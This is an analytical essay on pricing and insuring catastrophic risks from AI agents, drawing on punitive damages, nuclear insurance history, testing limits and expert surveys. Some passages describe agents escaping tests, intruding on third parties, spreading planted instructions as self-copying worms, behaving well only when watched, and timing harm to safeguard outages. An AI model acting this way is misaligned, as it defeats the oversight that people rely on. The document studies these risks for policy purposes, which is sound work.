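The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a way to charge developers for the risk of disasters too large for them or their insurers to pay for. Courts add punitive damages to compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil and colleagues would expand these damages to cover uninsurable risks that a smaller accident reveals. The developer would then pay for those risks while it still had money.

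Take a developer worth $10bn that has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1tn of harm. The expected harm is $100m a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $1m. Suppose the same weakness also has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a near miss, an accident that does $10m of damage and could have been far worse. To charge the developer for the missing $99m a year, a court would have to award

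$99m ÷ 0.10 = $990m

in punitive damages after each near miss. The developer can afford that, and it now has a reason to fix the weakness before anything happens. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a court could look beyond the cost of cleaning up a contained breach and ask what a similar escape might have done elsewhere.

The method fails if the disaster is too likely. With the earlier example of a 1 per cent chance of a $1tn harm, the formula gives an award of $99bn, again far more than the developer owns.

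Courts would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If an expert put the yearly chance of disaster at one in 1,000 instead of one in 10,000, the award would rise from $990m to $9.9bn and take almost everything the developer has. Both sides would find qualified witnesses, and neither estimate would be easy to disprove. A court or legislature might have to set a schedule of awards, which would make them more predictable but less accurate.

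American law is another obstacle. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the $990m in the example is 99 times the damage. A supporter could argue that the ratio should account for potential harm, which the Court has sometimes considered, but nobody knows whether the Court would accept an estimate of this kind.

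Weil and colleagues expect that insurers might have to cover liability from near misses. This would give insurers a strong reason to investigate small accidents, if they could price the risk. But some states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages. Developers there would have to pay the whole punitive award themselves. This gives a rich company a stronger incentive to take care, but the judgment-proof problem returns if the company is too poor to pay.

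The most serious objection is that a developer facing a $990m penalty for a $10m accident has a strong reason to hide it. It could pay the victim generously to stay silent, or classify the incident as routine. Other developers and insurers would then lose the kind of information that made the anaesthesia project useful. A developer might also fix the cause of the visible accident but leave the rarer danger in place, so that near misses became less frequent while the chance of disaster stayed the same. Mandatory reporting, with a separate penalty for concealment, would make developers less likely to hide accidents. Investigators would also need enough access to the system to tell whether a fix had removed the underlying weakness.

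## Deciding which losses cannot be priced

Insurance premiums and punitive damages for near misses both depend on an estimate of how likely a disaster is. For some agent failures, nobody has a usable estimate. Insurers tend to call such losses uninsurable, a word that covers three different problems. A remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

### Too expensive, impossible to estimate or impossible to compensate

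A loss is **too expensive** to insure when the buyer and insurer could agree on the odds but no price suits both. For example, a hypothetical firm using the shared model gains $20,000 a year from its agent but would have to pay $37,250 for cover. Cheaper capital, a backup model or a government backstop could close that gap.

A loss is **impossible to estimate** when the evidence is consistent with almost any premium. If the yearly chance of losing $500,000 could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, the expected yearly loss is between $5 and $5,000. An insurer can still sell a little cover at a guessed price, because it knows the most it can lose, but it can't claim that the price reflects the risk. A subsidy doesn't help, because nobody knows how large it should be.

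A loss is **impossible to compensate** when nobody is left to pay or receive the money, or when money can't repair the harm. We may still be able to estimate how likely such a loss is. Astronomers can roughly calculate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth, but an insurance policy against the end of civilisation would be worthless at any premium. A charge collected in advance might discourage dangerous conduct, in which case it would work as a tax.

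### Five questions

These questions separate the three problems.

1. **Can the parties define the event and verify that it happened?** Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes special liability rules for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A dollar threshold could settle the first half of that definition, but lawyers could argue for years over what "easily could have" happened.
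2. **Does any evidence bound its frequency?** An upper bound is enough, if it is low enough to support a premium that someone would pay.
3. **Is the loss bounded relative to available capital?** This means the total across all policies that one cause could hit.
4. **Will payer and claimants still exist afterwards?**
5. **Does the system stay the same between measurement and use?** A rate measured on last spring's agent may say little about its replacement.

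If the answer to the first, second or fifth question is no, the loss is hard or impossible to estimate. An unbounded loss makes cover too expensive, and no one can be compensated for a loss that nobody survives. None of the six conditions that Leung and colleagues used corresponds directly to survival or stability, probably because insurers can take both for granted with fires and car crashes.

| Event | Defined and verified? | Frequency evidence? | Bounded relative to capital? | Payer and claimants survive? | System stays the same? | Verdict |
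|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at a model provider | Yes | Some | Yes, with limits | Yes | Mostly | Can be priced |
| Mass deletion after a faulty update | Yes, with good logs | Little | Only with low limits | Yes | No | Too expensive at high limits |
| Agents intruding on third parties | Usually | Tests and a few incidents | Only with policy limits | Usually | No | Impossible to estimate above low limits |
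| Self-spreading malicious instruction | Partly | Demonstrations only | No | Mostly | No | Impossible to estimate |
| AI-enabled biological attack | The attack yes, AI's part often not | Almost none | No | In part | No | Impossible to estimate, and only partly possible to compensate |
| Irreversible loss of human control | No | None | No | Perhaps not | No | Impossible to compensate |

Anyone can measure how long an **outage at a model provider** lasts, and providers publish accounts of past ones. In the illustrative portfolio, a day offline costs $12m. The next outage will probably resemble earlier ones, even though providers change their systems constantly. An insurer that got the price wrong by half could correct it at the next renewal.

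**Mass deletion after a faulty update** would combine two kinds of event that have happened separately. An agent deleted a PocketOS database, and CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to customers around the world. Nobody has seen an update make thousands of agents delete live data on the same day, and tests run before the update wouldn't reveal the defect because the update itself changes the system. If a defect hit 300 firms, for example, the insurer would pay $150m with a limit of $500,000 per firm and $15m with a limit of $50,000. An error in estimating the defect's probability therefore matters much less with the lower limit.

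Most evidence on **agents intruding on third parties** comes from hacking tests, including the attack on Hugging Face and the ten AISI runs. It proves that such intrusions happen, but it doesn't establish a rate for ordinary customers. The damage depends on the security of systems that neither the insurer nor the policyholder has examined. An insurer can therefore choose how much it is willing to lose, but it can't estimate the average loss above that amount.

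#### A malicious instruction that copies itself

Leung and colleagues list AI worms among their threats and describe them mainly as a way for planted instructions to spread. How far one spreads depends on R, the average number of further agents that each infected agent infects:

R = agents contacted × chance that each contact succeeds.

If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one agent reaches 1 ÷ (1 − R) agents on average. If each infected agent writes to 20 others and 4.5 per cent of them obey the instruction, R is 0.9 and the average outbreak reaches ten agents. If 5.5 per cent obey, R is 1.1. In a simple model of a million agents that contact each other at random, most outbreaks still die out at that level, but about one in six reaches roughly 176,000 agents.

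A difference of one percentage point in the success rate therefore separates a nuisance from a disaster. A test could measure one instruction's success rate against one set of agents to that precision, but an attacker can rewrite the instruction. Researchers have only demonstrations to work from, and nobody knows how often attackers will release worms.

#### Biological attacks and loss of control

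After a **biological attack**, investigators could often establish that somebody had released a pathogen. They would find it harder to show what an AI system contributed, since the attacker may also have had training and accomplices. Past attacks are a poor guide to how often future ones will happen, because that depends on the intentions and abilities of a few people, and AI may change their abilities. A pandemic could cost trillions, whereas Trout doubts that the ordinary insurance market would offer much more than $500m of cover for AI catastrophes. Governments could still compensate survivors for lost income and medical bills, but they could not compensate the people who died.

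**Loss of human control** covers a wide range of events. In one case, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, but the company stopped them and could afford to pay for the damage. The verdict in the table applies only to a loss of control that people can't reverse. There is no agreed way to tell when such a loss has begun, and no record from which to calculate its frequency. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) points out that governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe either.

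### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

Engineers who certify aircraft software have long faced the second question. A common target for life-critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets such a target. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy. Redundant copies don't remove the problem, because showing that they fail independently would take tests of similar length.

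In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini put the point in terms of belief. Suppose an observer initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible, and a system then runs for T years without failing. The probability that it will run for another t years without failing is

T ÷ (T + t).

After 20 clean years, the chance of 20 more is 50 per cent, and the chance of a failure in the next year is almost 5 per cent. Reducing that yearly chance to one in 10,000 would take about 10,000 clean years. Greater confidence requires evidence from outside the operating record, such as a mathematical proof or a very simple design, neither of which large AI models currently offer.

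Running millions of copies of an AI agent quickly produces enough data to estimate how often copies make mistakes separately, but not how often a disaster involves all of them at once. A million copies complete 30,000 years of work in 11 days, enough to bound a failure rate of one in 10,000 per copy per year. But if they all run the same model, those 11 days amount to a single trial of a disaster that involves every copy.

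### When conduct depends on who is watching

The calculations so far assume that a clean test is at least some evidence of safety. That assumption fails if an agent can recognise a test and behaves well only then. Suppose an underwriter gives an agent a 75 per cent chance of being sound, a 20 per cent chance of being careless everywhere, and a 5 per cent chance of causing harm only when nobody is watching. A long series of clean tests rules out carelessness, so the chance that the agent is harmful falls from 25 to about 6 per cent. But that 6 per cent is now entirely the chance that it causes harm only when nobody is watching, which has risen from 5 per cent and which further tests of the same type will never lower.

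Safeguards are also harder to assess if an agent can respond to them. Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021) make a related criticism of reactor safety calculations in *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* They argue that these calculations cannot account for dependence between a plant's protections and the events that test them, and that analysts therefore underestimate the risk.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be for agents. Two safeguards are both down in one hour out of 10,000, at random. A fault that occurs once a year, at a random time, has a one in 10,000 chance of falling in such an hour. An agent that could detect these hours and wait for them would have a 58 per cent chance of finding at least one in a year. An underwriter who multiplies two failure rates together is assuming that agents don't wait in this way, though nobody has shown that deployed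 agents do.

### The dismal theorem

Even with a probability distribution, the expected harm may not be finite. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman asked how much a society should give up today to have one more unit of consumption in a future that might include a climate catastrophe. Under certain assumptions, the amount has no upper limit, a result he called the dismal theorem.

The argument starts from the idea that an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Economists often write that dollar's value as C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, a tenfold fall in consumption makes the extra dollar worth 100 times as much. If each further tenfold fall is only ten times less likely than the one before, it adds ten times as much to the expected value, and the sum grows without limit.

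Weitzman explained why probabilities might fall so slowly. People have to estimate from limited data how widely outcomes scatter, and allowing for errors in that estimate thickens the tail. As consumption approaches zero, the value of a dollar then grows faster than the probability shrinks. If people knew the scatter exactly, a bell curve for the logarithm of consumption would make extreme falls rare enough to keep the sum finite. An infinite average loss under a Pareto curve comes instead from the size of the loss in dollars.

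William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is thick enough and the value of consumption rises without bound as people approach destitution. If survival has a very large but finite value, the expected harm is finite too. Taken literally, the theorem would also imply that society should spend almost everything it has on preventing any catastrophe with such a tail, and there may be several.

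Nordhaus's objection to the infinity is convincing, but once an analyst bounds the worst harm, the answer depends heavily on that bound, and the data give little help in choosing it. An insurer avoids this problem because a policy limit caps what it can owe. The problem remains for anyone deciding whether to deploy a system whose worst failure could harm everyone.

### How well nuclear insurers priced rare accidents

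Insurers may be able to price a risk soundly even when there have been few claims. The best example is nuclear power, where insurers had very few accidents to learn from. Supporters of AI insurance say these insurers still estimated the risk better than the government's engineers did.

Trout's two 2024 papers rely on the nuclear precedent but don't give figures for its accuracy. In one, Trout argues that nuclear insurers model the causes of accidents because they have too few claims to estimate risk by counting them. The other is about losses that insurers can't cover at all. Trout's 2025 article gives the figures. Insurers estimated one accident in 400 reactor-years, while the Rasmussen Report, a 1975 government study, estimated one in 20,000. Trout says later accident data showed that the insurers were more accurate.

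#### Where the figure of 1 in 400 comes from

No insurer published that estimate. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, derived it while advising the American nuclear regulator on how to pay for closing down reactors. They worked backwards from premiums:

implied chance = part of premium meant for losses ÷ cost of a major accident to the insurer.

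The average liability premium was $380,000 per reactor, and about 70 per cent of it was for losses. If a major accident cost the insurers $73m, one of the values Chernick and colleagues used, the premium implies an annual chance of about 1 in 270. If it cost the full $160m limit, the implied chance is about 1 in 600. Chernick and colleagues adjusted for interest, refunds and rising limits, and arrived at roughly 1 in 200 to 1 in 500.

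They assumed that the part of the premium meant for losses included no loading, or extra charge for bearing risk. Underwriters surveyed by Kunreuther and colleagues did add a loading when experts disagreed. If nuclear insurers had added the same loading, a premium that seems to imply a probability of 1 in 400 would imply about 1 in 1,080.

The dates are a bigger problem. The Rasmussen Report came out four years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the premiums were for 1981, two years after it, so only the insurers knew about the accident. By then, anyone could have reached a figure similar to theirs by dividing one meltdown by the several hundred years that American reactors had run combined.

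Earlier premiums look less impressive. According to *An Actuarial Note on Experience Rating Nuclear Property Insurance*, the property pools had earned about $47m by the end of 1971 against losses of nearly $15m, a substantial profit. But a single accident could have cost more than twice what they had earned. Chernick and colleagues report that the main property pool had collected $242m in premiums by 1979, and their figures for property claims from Three Mile Island total $300m. That loss might have been bad luck, so it doesn't prove that the premiums were too low, but it does show that years of profit were no evidence that the premiums were accurate.

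#### Whether later data proved the insurers right

For the later data, Trout cites a regulator's report, *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (Taylor, 1992), which describes a method based on near misses. Analysts estimate the chance that each incident at a plant would have gone on to damage the reactor core. They then add up these chances and divide by the number of reactor-years.

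The estimated risk fell sharply after the 1970s, when a few events dominated it. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant made up 93 per cent of the total for 1975. Taylor considers the trend reliable but warns that the absolute frequency, which is needed to decide whether 1 in 400 was right, "has large uncertainties", partly because the analysts often lacked failure rates for individual plants.

The accident record doesn't show which estimate is right either. One meltdown in about 500 reactor-years gives a 95 per cent interval for the annual risk per reactor of roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, which just about includes both estimates. Chernick and colleagues calculated that their range implied another major accident for the liability insurers within about 2.5 to 5 years, but none occurred. Even if 70 reactors had each kept a 1 in 400 chance of an accident a year, though, there would have been a 17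 per cent chance of ten years without one. Over 40 years that chance would be less than 0.1 per cent, but the plants had changed by then. Taylor reports that changes after Three Mile Island made one important emergency water system between 5 and 100 times more reliable.

The insurers' estimate may therefore have been reasonable in 1981 and far too high soon afterwards. Their engineers' ratings of individual plants are better evidence of the insurers' skill. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. An insurer might similarly be able to rank AI agents by risk, even if it can't estimate how often any of them will cause a disaster.

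#### What carries over to AI agents

Nuclear insurers also price only the lower part of the damage. *Capping Environmental Liability (2000)* describes liability caps that fall below any plausible estimate of a worst-case accident. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings (2015)* fitted nuclear damage with a tail exponent of about 0.55, which makes the expected damage infinite unless the damage has an upper limit. If that limit is assumed to be the damage from Fukushima, the expected loss is $1.5bn a year, with a standard deviation of $8bn.

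Reactors are also easier to assess than agents. They stay in one place, their operators must report incidents to the regulator, and they don't behave better during inspections. Analysts could apply the near-miss method to AI by estimating how likely each escape or intrusion was to have become a catastrophe. This would be worth doing, if only to see whether the total rises or falls. Reactor analysts can list the barriers that remained between an incident and a meltdown, but nobody has a comparable list, with failure rates, for an escaped agent.

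Trout concludes from the history of insurance that insurers are fairly good at pricing dangers they recognise but fail with dangers they never considered. Life insurers had planned for epidemics and coped with COVID-19, while business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Insurers also had not foreseen the attacks of September 2001, and afterwards they raised the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport more than 275-fold.

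His evidence from cyber insurance is weaker. Claims amounted to only 32.4 per cent of American cyber premiums in 2017, the year of NotPetya, but some of the largest NotPetya claims, including Merck's, were on property policies. The lesson also offers limited reassurance about AI catastrophes, because insurers can recognise a danger without knowing how often it will occur. They have already heard of AI worms and loss of control, but life insurers also had long records of epidemics, and nuclear insurers had at least one meltdown on record.

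### Asking experts

If past losses give no guide, an insurer or government can ask people who know the technology, but estimates differ widely. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment of humanity. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least 10 per cent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI causes human extinction by 2100, while people with strong records in forecasting other events gave 0.38 per cent.

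Newer models estimate narrower quantities. In 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model separately estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The estimates come from human experts and from AI models acting as experts, and a simulation combines them. Separate estimates make it easier to see where experts disagree, but small disagreements multiply when the estimates are combined. If two experts differ by a factor of three on each of five estimates, always in the same direction, their final answers differ by a factor of 243.

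Trout proposes paying experts in a way that rewards honest answers. The method, called the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks each respondent for an opinion and for a prediction of what the others will say. It then pays more for answers that turn out to be surprisingly common:

score = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share).

Suppose 30 per cent of respondents say that the chance of a disaster exceeds 1 per cent, when the group predicted that only 20 per cent would. Those respondents score ln(1.5), or about 0.4, and everyone else scores slightly below zero. In theory, a respondent who expects others to be honest does best by being honest too. Trout would include developers because they have private information, but would make independent experts a large majority of the respondents. He would also leave out a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

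The method could reduce deliberate understatement, which is a danger when answers affect fees. It can't supply knowledge that honest experts lack, and experts who learned from the same papers may share the same mistake. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more tests.

### Asking markets

Market prices also combine opinions, but they can't measure the probability of the worst outcomes. A contract that pays $1 after human extinction is worth nothing to its buyer, however likely extinction is. For smaller disasters, the time until payment distorts the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a disaster happens within ten years and trades at 5 cents, although the true chance is 0.1 per cent. A trader who sells it must set aside 95 cents to earn 5. If the deposit earns no interest, the trader gives up about 46 cents that the money could have earned over ten years at 4 per cent a year, so nobody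 has a reason to sell the contract and push its price down.

Insurance quotes are no easier to interpret. Insurers quoted Trout 6 to 10 per cent of the limit for AI catastrophe cover. The cost of capital is a more likely explanation for these prices than an expected disaster every 10 to 17 years, which is what they would imply if read as probabilities. An insurer that sets aside the whole limit and needs a 10 per cent return must charge about 10 per cent of the limit, even if it thinks a disaster is very unlikely.

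### What to do without a credible price

#### Caps on exposure

An insurer that can't estimate a loss can still cap how much it would pay. Suppose the illustrative insurer covers intrusions on third parties with a sublimit of $20,000 for each of its 1,000 firms, so that it can owe at most $20m. If it holds that sum and needs a 10 per cent return, capital costs about $2,000 per policy. Raising the yearly chance of a claim from 0.1 to 1 per cent then adds only $180 to the premium. The unknown probability therefore hardly affects the price, but each firm would pay more than $2,000 a year for $20,000 of cover, and many would sensibly refuse.

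#### Restricted permissions

Limits on what an agent can do may turn a loss that nobody can estimate into an ordinary one. In the example of the self-spreading instruction, R was 1.1 when each agent could write to 20 others. If software outside the agents' control lets each agent write to only ten others, R falls to 0.55 and the average outbreak reaches about two agents. The limit still works if an attacker's success rate rises from 5.5 to 9 per cent, because R stays below 1.

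Leung and colleagues similarly think that agents combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication need controls before they need insurance. Firms would give up some useful automation, but they would no longer depend on estimates of how many people are attempting attacks.

#### Safety requirements before deployment

A regulator could refuse to let an agent do a job until its developer shows that the failure rate is low enough for that job. Testing can sometimes provide this evidence for harm that copies of the agent cause independently of one another. If the developer can afford 30,000 hours of realistic testing and the agent never fails, the results support an upper bound of one failure per 10,000 hours, so the agent should do only work where that rate is tolerable. More dangerous work would need another safeguard, such as an approval step or a physical limit.

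Nuclear regulators had to decide how far to trust calculated probabilities in rules of this kind. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, advised them to use these estimates to supplement traditional engineering methods, and never as the sole or primary basis for a decision. This advice seems right for AI too, where the estimates rest on less evidence.

#### Public compensation and fees

Governments can promise to compensate victims without knowing how likely a loss is, as they do after many disasters. Trout would make developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophic events up to a cap, and suggests that raising the cap much above $200bn would make them only slightly more careful. The victims or the public would most likely bear any harm above the cap.

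For losses that insurers can't cover, Trout would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the survey of experts and the amount of computing used. The American government once charged reactor operators for its nuclear guarantee at a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power, so careful operation didn't lower the bill. A fee based on risk could improve on this, but it would depend on which experts' estimates were used. The tournament's two medians would produce fees that differ by a factor of eight. Even so, charging nothing is no more neutral, because it treats the chance of disaster as zero.

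Trout would spend the money on safety research and have the government add more to projects that several developers support. Under the formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4m, the project gets $4m. If four developers give $1m each, it gets (4 × √$1m)², or $16m, of which the government pays $12m. The scheme would need a way to stop developers from disguising one contribution as several. The research might reduce the chance of a catastrophe, but the fund couldn't compensate anyone for extinction.

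#### Not deploying

The remaining choice is to leave a system switched off, or to confine it to uses in which it can't cause the loss. A break-even calculation can help even when nobody knows the probability. Suppose a deployment would bring $10bn of benefits a year and its worst failure would cost $100tn. The deployment is worthwhile on average only if the yearly chance of that failure is below one in 10,000. Tests of manageable length don't show that the chance is that low, even if they run without a failure, and neither do estimates from experts who disagree by a factor of eight or more.

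If the true chance is one in a million, people who follow this reasoning give up $10bn a year for very little, and a less careful competitor may deploy a similar system anyway. Trout says that halting AI development because insurance is unavailable would be a pyrrhic victory. His argument is reasonable when the loss is merely too expensive for private insurers, since a mutual or a government could then pay. It is much weaker when nobody could compensate the loss, because a policy would leave victims no better off.
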